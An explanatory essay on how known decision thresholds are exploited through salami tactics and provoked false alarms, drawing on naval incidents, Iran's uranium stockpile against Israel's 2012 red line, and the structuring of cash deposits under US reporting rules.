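# Exploiting a Known Threat Threshold: Salami Tactics, Provoked False Alarms, and Whether Hidden or Random Thresholds Help

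## Decision thresholds and the two ways to exploit them

A decision threshold is the level of evidence above which someone acts. Smoke alarms have one, as do banks that report large cash deposits, programs that block suspicious network traffic, and governments that must judge whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or an invasion. A defender (a state, an institution or a program) faces a counterpart whose intentions are hidden, and takes defensive action when the signs of hostility pass the threshold. It can err by acting against an innocent counterpart, which is a false alarm, or by letting a hostile act pass, which is a missed attack.

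Both errors can happen by accident, but someone who knows the threshold can also cause them deliberately. An adversary can take something large in pieces, each too small to trigger a response, a method usually called salami tactics. A third party can stage or forge signs of hostility until an innocent counterpart appears to have crossed the threshold, which is a provoked false alarm. The defender might respond by hiding the threshold, drawing it at random or switching to another test. It is not obvious whether any of these leaves the defender better off, because a change that hinders one exploit tends to help the other.

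### The signal and the two errors

A household smoke detector is about the simplest example of a decision threshold. Smoke particles scatter light onto a sensor, a circuit turns the sensor's current into a voltage, and the alarm sounds when the voltage exceeds a preset value, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Invisible Smoke*. Dust and cooking fumes also scatter light, so the voltage is a noisy signal of fire.

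Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of such problems, uses two overlapping distributions of evidence, one for innocent counterparts and one for hostile ones. Suppose that innocent counterparts show 5 units of suspicious evidence on average and hostile ones 12, and that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 3. A defender with a threshold of 10 then acts against about 5% of innocent counterparts and misses about 25% of hostile ones. Lowering the threshold to 8 cuts the misses to 9% but raises the false alarms to 16%. Moving the threshold can only trade one error for the other, whereas better evidence reduces both. If the standard deviation fell to 1.5, a threshold of 8 would give false alarms about 2% of the time and misses less than 1%.

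Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, works the sum for an animal that hears a noise which may be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs 10,000 calories if there is one. If *p* is the probability of a lion, staying costs 10,000*p* on average, so the animal should flee whenever 10,000*p* is more than 100, which is to say whenever *p* is above 1%. The general rule is to act when

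*p* > (cost of responding) / (cost of the attack).

If an animal flees from noises right at its threshold, a 1% chance of a real threat, 99 in 100 of those flights will be false alarms. Nesse argues that an alarm with this error rate is working properly.

War is different because the response is ruinous too. When responding would do nearly as much harm as the attack, the rule implies that the defender should wait until it is nearly certain that the attack is real. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a country is unlikely to go to war over a few drunken soldiers who stray across its border. He argued that even a firm commitment does not operate below some threshold.

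The US Navy made both errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had an Iraqi jet on their screens for nine minutes but did not defend the ship, and the jet fired a missile that killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf and, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on those rules, stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. In July 1988 Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had seven minutes to judge an approaching aircraft while fighting Iranian gunboats. He shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*. The official investigation listed the thought of the *Stark* among the human factors behind his decision.

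The new rules explain only part of the disaster. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's own history of the event, describes how the *Vincennes* crew attributed a military transponder signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, to the airliner, and came to believe that the plane was diving at them while their own radar showed it climbing. The lower threshold made this bad evidence more dangerous. David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, was watching the same aircraft. He pointed a missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot with a warning receiver react. The plane kept climbing without reacting, and Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. His test gave him a better signal, which is the only remedy that reduces both kinds of error at once. Unfortunately, he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information than he did, and did not share his conclusion.

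### Nine units at a time, or three forged ones

The bell curve and lion examples both assume that the evidence does not depend on the threshold. An intelligent adversary can choose how much evidence to give off, which makes the error rates of little use. The defender with a threshold of 10 missed a quarter of its hostile counterparts, but if they all learn the threshold and can hold their evidence at 9, it will miss every one. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the same weakness in programs that learn to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Many such programs rely on future data resembling past data, and an attacker who controls some of the data can easily break that assumption.

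Barreno and colleagues sort attacks partly by the error the attacker wants. An integrity attack seeks a missed detection, as when a virus author wants a filter to pass the virus. An availability attack usually seeks a false alarm. Their example is an unscrupulous merchant who wants to harm a rival by making a security system block the rival's customers as intruders. Smoke detectors are vulnerable to both kinds. Liu and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to make commercial detectors sound in clean air and stay silent in smoke, without touching the devices.

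Suppose a defender acts when the evidence exceeds 10 units, and each unit an adversary takes produces one unit of evidence. An adversary using salami tactics takes 9 units at a time, which leaves a small margin for noise. Because the defender judges each act separately, the count restarts at zero each time. After ten rounds the adversary holds 90 units, and the evidence has never exceeded the defender's threshold.

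Suppose an innocent counterpart happens to show 8 units. On the bell curve given earlier, about one innocent party in six shows at least that much. A third party that wants the defender to attack this counterpart needs to forge only three units, which bring the total to 11, and the defender attacks.

The obvious repair is to move the threshold.

| Threshold | Units the adversary takes per step | Steps needed to take 90 units | Forged units needed against the innocent party |
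|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 15 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 forces the adversary to take three more steps but cuts the forger's work by two thirds. At 7, the defender attacks the innocent party without any forgery. Raising the threshold to 15 makes forgery harder but lets the adversary take 14 units at a time. A lower threshold only slows the adversary, who still eventually gets all 90 units unless each step has its own downside. But a difference of a few units can determine whether framing an innocent party is difficult or requires no effort.

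An adversary may also be able to move the threshold. In Schelling's account, an unchallenged trespass becomes a precedent, and the next, larger trespass starts from there. Barreno and colleagues describe a close parallel in spam filters that retrain on incoming mail. The attacker first sends harmless messages built from the words of the planned spam, and the filter learns to let those words through.

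### The origin of "salami tactics"

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. The Communists won 17% of the vote in the 1945 elections and controlled the country within a few years. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in a party journal article that TIME reported in April 1952. He described asking for a little more each day, as one cuts a salami. For example, the party first requested state control of the banks and only later the nationalization of the three largest. Rákosi may not have invented the name, since *Salami and Reparations*, an account of the takeover, quotes him recalling that people called the method that at the time.

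The salami metaphor only partly fits Rákosi's story. Soviet troops occupied the country, which by his own account ruled out armed revolt, and the party controlled the secret police completely from the first day rather than taking it over gradually.

Schelling turned the phrase "salami tactics" into a general point about thresholds. His example is a child whose parents have forbidden him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, stands up, wades without going deeper, and then goes a little deeper. Each step differs little from what his parents have just allowed. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) gives a definition that scholars of international politics can test, which is the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving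 the other to accept it or reverse it. If the change is small enough, the other side loses less by accepting it than by reversing it.

### How others learn the threshold

Both exploits depend on knowing roughly where the threshold is, and often the defender has announced it. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for a red line, meaning a publicly declared threshold with a threat attached, before Iran finished the second of three stages of uranium enrichment, as UN News reported in *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action*. Governments have good reason to announce thresholds because deterrence, as Schelling stresses, works on the other side's intentions, and a threat that nobody has heard of cannot change them. But the adversary also learns from the announcement how far it can go without crossing the threshold.

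Other thresholds are set by law and published. A US bank must generally report any cash transaction of more than $10,000, according to *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations. The figure would be hard to keep secret, since thousands of bank clerks have to apply the rule.

A defender that has not stated its threshold may still reveal it through its past conduct. In an episode Schelling retells from the war between Rome and Carthage, Rome declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys later sought new allies in Spain, the Volciani told them to look where nobody had heard of Saguntum. An enemy could infer what Rome would let pass from that one case, just as the Volciani did.

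An adversary with no record to study can probe for the threshold. In Schelling's example, it stops a convoy or flies over a border, calls this an accident if the other side objects, and carries on if it does not. The probe carries little risk because the excuse is ready in advance. Adversaries can probe software in the same way. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a black-box attack as one by an adversary who knows almost nothing about a system but can submit inputs and see the decisions. NIST considers these the most practical attacks, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

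If the defender is a program, an attacker may also be able to read the threshold directly. In what NIST calls a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its design and settings. Much of that knowledge is easy to get when the defender is mass-produced. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who wants to attack a smoke detector can buy the same model and practise on it at home. An attacker has no similar way to study a naval captain. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, rules of engagement never draw a line that automatically authorizes force, except when the other side fires first, and leave the rest to the judgement of the person on the scene. An outsider cannot look up what the captain will decide, and even the captain cannot be sure in advance.

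### Concealed, randomized and cumulative tests

A concealed threshold is a fixed threshold that the defender does not disclose. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed something close to this in 1954 when he argued, in Schelling's summary, against letting the enemy know when, where and how the United States would react to aggression. Concealment works against an adversary who can only read announcements, but much less well against one who can probe, because the threshold stays the same from one probe to the next. In the ten-unit example, an adversary can take 5 units, then 6, then 7, and see which amount triggers a response.

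A randomized threshold is one the defender draws by chance from a range, so even the defender does not know it beforehand. Schelling suggests a rough form, "an occasional booby trap placed at random", for a country that cannot build a reliable trip-wire everywhere. If the defender draws a new threshold each time, the result of the last probe is a poor guide to the next step, and nine units are no longer safe. But some draws may fall below 8, in which case the innocent counterpart suffers a false alarm that nobody provoked.

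A cumulative test responds to the running total of small steps, not to each step alone. It catches the adversary who takes nine units at a time on the second step, when the total reaches 18. But evidence from innocent behavior adds up too. A counterpart that shows 8 units this month and 8 the next has reached 16 without doing anything wrong. The defender therefore has to subtract what an innocent party normally shows or let old evidence expire, and an adversary who learns the allowance or the expiry date can plan around it.

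## Iran's uranium and Israel's announced limit

Netanyahu's red line of September 2012 was a cumulative test that applied to Iran's total stock of medium-enriched uranium. Over the next fourteen months, Iran's total output went well past the limit, but its stock stayed below it because Iran converted much of the uranium into a form that did not count. Iran also added centrifuges and uranium enriched to lower levels, which the limit did not cover.

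### The 240-kilogram line

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges separate the two by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Once uranium-235 makes up 20% of the uranium, only four of those 140 atoms remain for each atom of uranium-235. Reaching 20% therefore takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90% that bomb makers want.

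In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) predicted that Iran would finish this medium stage by the following spring or summer. It would then need a few months, possibly a few weeks, to make enough bomb-grade uranium for a first weapon. He drew the line at uranium because enriching it takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants that Israel could see and bomb, while Iran could build a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that foreign intelligence services might never find.

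Netanyahu drew his line at a mark labelled 90% on a cartoon of a bomb, without giving a figure in kilograms. Arms Control Wonk (2012) explained that the percentages measured progress towards the material for one bomb, but a viewer could easily have mistaken the mark for 90% enrichment. The Forward's *Israel's credibility on line over Iran threats* put the limit at 240 to 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) put the amount needed slightly lower, at 225 kg.

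The analyst Shashank Joshi, quoted in an essay in Israel National News, said that Israeli officials widely used the 240 kg figure in private. He saw a problem with it because Iran was free to produce anything up to that amount, and one kilogram more would force Israel to choose "humiliation or war".

### The stockpile, report by report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, published new figures every three months. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012), dated four weeks before the speech, recorded that Iran had produced 189.4 kg of the 20% gas but had only 91.4 kg in storage. Iran had diluted 1.6 kg and sent 96.3 kg to a plant at Isfahan that turns the gas into solid uranium oxide for the fuel plates of a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges cannot enrich the oxide unless it is first turned back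 into gas, so most people tracking the limit did not count it.

| IAEA report | Total produced (kg) | Converted, in process or diluted (kg) | Left as gas (kg) | Growth in gas since last report (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 97.9 | 91.4 | |
| November 2012 | 232.8 | 97.9 | 134.9 | 43.5 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 113 | 167 | 32 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 142 | 182 | 15 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 186.7 | 185.8 | 4 |

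The second row comes from the IAEA's November 2012 report. For February 2013, the Jerusalem Center gives the total and the amount removed, and *IAEA Iran Report* (Loehrke and Demus, 2013) gives the 167 kg that remained. The May figure for gas comes from the Reuters story *Diplomats* (Dahl, 2013), and the last row comes from Trend's *Iran's Uranium Stock Stagnates as Reactor Delayed, IAEA Says* (2013).

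Iran's total output passed 250 kg during the winter, so without conversion the stock would have exceeded Israel's limit within months of the speech. Iran then continued to make between 43 and 49 kg in each interval, but the amount it added to its gas stock fell from 43 kg to 4 kg. The IAEA (2013) reported that about 196 kg remained as gas in November 2013.

### What is known of Iran's reasons

Iran said it needed the oxide for a medical research reactor, The Express Tribune reported, and it also described the conversion as a confidence-building measure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Iran had been running the reactor partly on fuel it had made itself since the summer of 2012.

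The dates do not suggest that Iran converted uranium simply because Israel threatened it. Conversion began on 17 December 2011, nine months before Netanyahu's speech of 27 September 2012. Iran then declared to the IAEA that it had converted nothing between the day of the speech and 10 November. Its stock of gas grew by almost half between the August and November reports, which one would not expect if the threat had alarmed the government.

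The slowdown in 2013 is better evidence of deliberate restraint. A reactor's need for fuel would explain some conversion, but it less obviously explains why conversion took up almost all new output just as the stock neared 190 kg. Diplomats told Dahl that Iran appeared to be holding the stock down. Israel National News quotes the Wall Street Journal as writing in April 2013 that Iranian officials were keeping it below 250 kg to ward off international pressure. Neither account includes an Iranian official's statement that the limit was the reason, so the motive remains an inference from the numbers.

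Yuval Steinitz, Israel's intelligence minister, accepted that Iran was staying below the line but was not reassured. According to NDTV, he told reporters that Iran was biding its time and building enrichment plants before a final push. A government that wanted to avoid an attack that year and keep the option of a bomb for later would have done the same.

Others argued that Iran had already crossed the line. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, pointed out that Iran had left about 80 kg as powder rather than making it into finished fuel. The Forward reported that he thought Iran could turn the powder back into gas in about a week, which would have taken the stock past 250 kg. Others told the Carnegie Endowment that this conversion would be difficult, especially once the oxide was inside fuel plates. Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, doubted that outsiders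 would detect it, according to the Washington Institute, and he worried about enrichment plants that Iran had not declared. Whether Iran had complied therefore depended on the conversion of powder back into gas, which the speech had not covered.

### What grew outside the line

Israel's limit did not apply to uranium enriched up to 5%, the raw material for more 20% uranium. Iran's stock of it rose from 5,303 kg in November 2012 to 6,357 kg in May 2013 and 7,154 kg in November 2013, according to the IAEA. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of unwanted uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and enriching it to 5% removes about 121 of those 140.

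Iran also installed more centrifuges. Loehrke and Demus counted 2,255 more at the main plant, Natanz, in February 2013, including 180 of a newer model, the IR-2m. Jahn (2013) reported in *U.N. Atomic Agency* that by August Iran had more than 1,000 of the new machines, each three or four times as effective as the old type, and was preparing to install 2,000 more. At Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, Iran finished installing 2,784 centrifuges by November 2012 but ran only 696. The Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) found the same 696 running three months later. The idle machines did not add to the stockpile, but Iran could have started many of them at short notice.

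These machines reduced the warning time that the 240 kg limit provided. Netanyahu had chosen a point that would leave the world some months to react. Suppose that a plant needs eight weeks to bring 240 kg of 20% uranium to bomb grade. If Iran quadruples the number of machines, the same work takes two weeks, even though the stock has not grown.

Iran was also building a reactor at Arak that could produce plutonium, the other common bomb material, but kept postponing its startup. Those delays cannot be credited to the red line, because a limit on uranium would not have covered the reactor.

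### Why a defender accepts each step

Richard Maass, whose definition of salami tactics appeared earlier, also built a formal model of the choice that such small gains force on a defender. In *Salami Tactics*, an adversary has just made a gain that costs the defender an amount *i*. The defender also expects to lose *x* to later encroachments if it does nothing, so accepting costs *i* + *x*. Retaliating costs *r* and has a probability *v* of reversing the gain and preventing the later ones. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − *v*, the defender loses *i* + *x* anyway. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

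*i* + *x* < *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*),

which simplifies to

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

The defender acquiesces when retaliation would cost more than the present and future influence it can expect to save.

Suppose an adversary takes something worth 100 to the defender in ten slices of 10. The defender loses 30 by retaliating, and retaliation works half the time. If the defender thinks each slice is the last, *x* is zero and retaliation saves only 5 on average, so it accepts the loss. It reasons the same way ten times and loses everything. If it had known at the first slice that nine more would follow, it should have retaliated, because that would have saved 50 on average for a loss of 30.

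By the time the defender recognizes the pattern, too little may be left to justify retaliation. Suppose it realizes what is happening only at the seventh slice and cannot recover the first six. The four remaining slices are worth 40, and retaliation would save 20 on average. That is less than 30, so the defender should accept the loss even though it now understands the whole plan. In this example, retaliation is worthwhile through the fourth slice and only breaks even at the fifth.

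In a nuclear programme, unlike in the example, the slices are unequal. The last step, a working bomb, matters more to the defender than all the others combined, so the stake does not shrink as the adversary advances. An adversary close to a bomb therefore has more reason to expect a fight than one about to take the last strip of a disputed border.

Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive and illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819.

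- Retaliation would be costly for the defender. Spain's empire in the Americas was collapsing, and a war with the United States could have finished it.
- The defender is unlikely to reverse the gain. By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had seized every Spanish fort in Florida except one.
- The gain itself is cheap. President James Madison sent a single agent to West Florida, where local rebels then took the fort at Baton Rouge.
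- The defender does not fear much more to come. Madison blamed the intrusions on private adventurers, and American negotiators offered Spain a firm border with Mexico.
- The adversary expects further gains. Madison instructed his agents to start in West Florida and move on to the east.

Iran's programme met several of these conditions. An attack risked a regional war and could not erase what Iran's engineers had learned. Turning uranium gas into reactor fuel, whatever its other purposes, was a way to make Israel less afraid of the next step. However, the programme also brought severe sanctions. Maass allows for this with a second scenario, in which an adversary expects punishment but goes ahead because the gain is valuable and hard to undo. He uses it to explain Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The Florida and Russia cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Maass chose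 both for their close fit with its assumptions.

### Where red lines are weak

The political scientist Dan Altman has studied the same behavior, focusing on the line itself. In the slides for his talk *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018), he compares a fait accompli to grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he will not fight to get it back, whereas coercion would mean threatening him until he hands it over.

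Maass reports Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have gained territory about nine times more often by fait accompli than by coercive threat. Island seizures show why states might risk a fait accompli. Of the 36 that Altman counted since 1918, only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to war. But most land grabs were single events, and few states took slice after slice from the same neighbour. The nine-to-one figure therefore shows how common faits accomplis are, but it is little evidence of how often whole campaigns of them succeed.

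Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that adversaries look for gray areas. He finds that two thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. He identifies four weaknesses in red lines that invite a fait accompli. A line can be arbitrary, so that a point just beyond it looks much like a point just before it. It can be imprecise about where it runs, unverifiable if the defender cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it, or incomplete if it leaves another route open.

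The uranium line had three of these weaknesses. It was arbitrary, because nothing physical happens at 240 kg. It was imprecise about the oxide, and it was incomplete because it left out the centrifuges, the 5% stock and plutonium. Its strength was that inspectors could weigh the gas.

The other lines Israel might have drawn had different weaknesses. A nuclear test is very hard to mistake for anything else, and *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) discusses the case for using it as the standard. But a state that tests already has a bomb, and Israel itself built an arsenal without an acknowledged test. A ban on assembling a weapon would address the main concern directly, but it is the easiest of these limits to break in secret because, as Netanyahu pointed out, an adversary can do the assembly in a hidden workshop. A ban on all enrichment would have been the least arbitrary, since zero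 is a natural stopping point, but Iran had passed it years before, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to keep a large enrichment industry. A limit on quantity is the easiest of these to approach by small steps.

Lebovic argues that debates about kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges distract policymakers from what Iran wants. The same stockpile is alarming if Iran means to build a bomb and much less so if it wants a bargaining chip. But intentions are hard to observe, so defenders rely on things that inspectors can count.

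### The case for a clear line

Netanyahu told the General Assembly that red lines prevent war. He cited NATO's promise to defend its members and Kennedy's stand in the Cuban missile crisis, and said that Iran had backed off from closing the Strait of Hormuz after an American warning earlier that year. He also suggested that a clear warning to Saddam Hussein might have prevented the invasion of Kuwait. Netanyahu chose these examples to support his argument, and his suggestion about Kuwait can't be tested.

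The uranium figures are better evidence. It is usually hard to know whether a threat deterred an adversary, who may have been unable or unwilling to act anyway. The inspectors' counts show that Iran had the means. It had produced 324 kg by May 2013, within the period in which Netanyahu had predicted it would finish the medium stage, but it held only 182 kg as gas. In August, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Latest IAEA report on Iran another reason for cautious optimism* (2013) described the stock as "firmly below" the Israeli line.

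Earlier warnings had been much less effective. Joshi and Chalmers, in *Iran*, repeat an account that Iran had crossed seven American or Israeli red lines in fifteen years without facing military action, though it did incur heavy sanctions. Asculai (2012), in *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?*, went further, saying that the response had been only verbal. The 2012 line had advantages that a vaguer warning would lack. Its number was widely known, inspectors' quarterly reports could be checked against it, and Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

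The exact figure was useful to both sides. Iran knew how much uranium it could hold, much as a bank customer who knows the reporting limit can deposit just under it, but Iran also knew how to avoid a war. If a state doesn't announce its limit, as is the case with the United States over Taiwan, an adversary has less to exploit but also less to comply with. Keeping Iran below 240 kg was also valuable. Brookings' *What Is Iran's Nuclear Red Line?* argued that an Iran able to build a bomb was vastly preferable to one with even a few bombs, and that inspections would give months of warning before it went from being able to build a bomb to having one.

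The line also left time for diplomacy, as Netanyahu had said it would. In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with six powers, and by the following February it was diluting part of its 20% gas and converting the rest, as the IAEA (2014) confirmed. It had also stopped adding centrifuges at its enrichment plants. The agreement thus covered centrifuges, which Israel's line had not. Iran did not make 20% uranium again for seven years. Sanctions relief and inspections probably explain most of that period, so only the first year or so can clearly be credited to Israel's threat.

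### From the 2015 agreement to the strikes of June 2025

The full agreement of 2015 set more complete limits. It capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg of gas and the enrichment level at 3.67%, limited the number of centrifuges and required Iran to redesign the Arak reactor. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran issued a statement on 8 May 2019, cited in IAEA (2020), and began to drop its commitments a few at a time. In July it exceeded the stock cap and then the enrichment cap, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow.

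Iran announced each of these small steps in advance and said it would reverse them if it got relief from sanctions, so they were partly a form of bargaining. On 4 January 2021 Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20%, according to the IAEA (2021), and on 23 February it stopped the agreement's extra transparency measures after notifying the IAEA. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60%. At that level, the uranium contains two atoms of other isotopes for every three of uranium-235.

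Iran crossed Netanyahu's old limit soon afterwards. By early 2022 it had more uranium enriched to 20% than the amount that would have meant war in 2013, but Israel did not bomb the plants. The limit had become much less important by then because Iran was also accumulating more highly enriched uranium. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

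Over fifteen years, Iran raised its uranium enrichment in small steps from 5% to nearly bomb grade. It faced sanctions, sabotage and the assassination of its scientists, but no open attack on its enrichment plants. Then, in twelve days in June 2025, it lost much of its enrichment industry without having built a bomb. If Iran wanted a weapon, the steps had failed by then. If it wanted only the ability to build one, as a way to deter attack or win concessions, they worked for years and then provoked the attack they were meant to prevent.

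The 60% stock raised the stakes, but Maass's inequality points to a second cause, a fall in the cost of retaliation. In 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were Iran's main means of hitting back, and had damaged Iran's own air defences. American bombs that could reach Fordow raised the chance of success. In the ten-slice example, a defender who accepts the fifth and sixth slices when retaliation costs 30 should fight over the seventh if the cost drops to 15, because four slices are still at stake and retaliation would save 20 on average. An adversary who watches only the announced limit can miss this change, because the defender's actual threshold depends on its costs and chances of success, which can change without any announcement.

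Accounts also differ on what Israel was responding to. Israel said Iran had begun work on a weapon, but American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. If the agencies were right, Israel attacked a state that had put itself within reach of a bomb but had not decided to make one. Lebovic's complaint applies here because measuring Iran's uranium could not have settled whether Iran was building a weapon.

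After the strikes, Iran restricted inspections, and at the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify where the 60% uranium was or how much had survived. A limit in kilograms was enforceable in 2013 because inspectors could weigh the gas. Without inspectors, Israel would have no reliable way to tell whether Iran was below a new limit of the same kind.

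## Cash deposits kept under a reporting limit

Iran stayed under Israel's limit by turning gas into powder. Similarly, a bank customer in the United States can stay under the $10,000 limit for reporting cash by making two deposits instead of one. The limit dates from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and also applies to withdrawals and cash exchanges. The bank files a currency transaction report without accusing the customer of anything. The report records who moved the money so that investigators looking into drug dealing or tax evasion can find the transaction later.

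The $10,000 limit has stood for more than fifty years, while inflation has cut its value by well over 80%. It once singled out very large sums but now covers the cash sale of a used car. Lawyers use the term "structuring" for splitting a sum to avoid the report. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes two forms. A customer may deposit $9,900 on each of several days, or make several smaller deposits at one or more branches, sometimes within a single day.

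### Adding up deposits, punishing evasion and reporting suspicion

Splitting a cash deposit into smaller ones on the same day may not keep it under the limit. The eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat cash transactions made in one business day as a single transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person, even if they take place at different domestic branches. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon has therefore made a reportable deposit of $11,000. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that bank examiners use, adds that money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day.

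The bank's total of a customer's cash deposits goes back to zero the next day. Someone who deposits $9,900 on each of 250 business days puts almost $2.5 million into the bank without triggering the reporting rule. Each bank also adds up only its own transactions, so it misses cash the customer deposits at another bank the same afternoon. A longer window would catch more of this, but it would also catch a restaurant that takes in $3,000 in cash a day, which would pass $10,000 every fourth day.

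Congress made slower splitting a crime, even when the money is lawful. Prosecutors must prove that a person structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and meant to evade the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court required this proof in January 1994, in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, but Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the statute.

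This law made it an offence to keep deposits under the limit in order to avoid a report, so customers can no longer rely on staying below it. But investigators usually have to infer that purpose from a run of deposits just under the limit.

According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), a bank must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they are designed to evade the reporting rules. It must not tell the customer that it has done so. Although the $5,000 floor is public, nobody can look up how many deposits of $9,000 will make a particular bank suspicious, and the bank itself may not know until the deposits arrive.

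Many banks reported almost any transaction near the limit. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and other agencies told them that transactions near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report unless something suggests evasion. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, called the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for possible structuring inefficient and unnecessary.

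### A lower limit at the border, and perhaps a higher one elsewhere

Near the Mexican border, the Treasury has tried lowering the limit. In March 2025 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ordered money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions at a threshold of $200. In September it replaced that order with one meant to be easier on legitimate businesses (FinCEN, 2025). By March 2026 the threshold was $1,000 and applied in parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas (FinCEN, *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

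FinCEN's current order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in listed ZIP codes in five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico, though court injunctions exempt some Texas businesses. The line is incomplete in Altman's terms, because the order does not cover ordinary banks and a customer can avoid the lower limit by driving to a money transmitter in a nearby ZIP code that is not listed.

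The terms of the order are public, and FinCEN evidently expects people to adapt. It encourages businesses to report anyone who seems to be evading the $1,000 limit, even though suspicious activity reports at these businesses are still mandatory only at or above set amounts, the lowest of which is $2,000. Under the lower limit, far more innocent customers must also show identification and will appear in a government database.

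Bills in the Senate and House would instead raise the national reporting limit from $10,000 to $30,000. The Senate bill would also have the Treasury adjust the limit for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Andrea Gacki, FinCEN's director, told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury's leadership was discussing the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

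In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This is more promising than changing the reporting limit, because a long relationship is extra evidence. A launderer could still open an account years ahead or buy a business that already has one, but both take more time or money than splitting a deposit.

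### Lawful money in 252 of 278 cases

A currency report about an innocent person creates little more than paperwork. The crime of structuring made mistakes much more harmful because it allowed the government to take the person's money. Once a judge found probable cause, agents could seize an account through civil forfeiture, a procedure against the property rather than its owner. To keep the money, the government then had to show that structuring had more likely than not occurred. The IRS acknowledges that this power applies whether or not the money came from a crime.

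TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations between fiscal years 2012 and 2014 in which structuring was the main basis for a civil seizure. It could identify the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those 278, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was involved in other illegal activity. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. The government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

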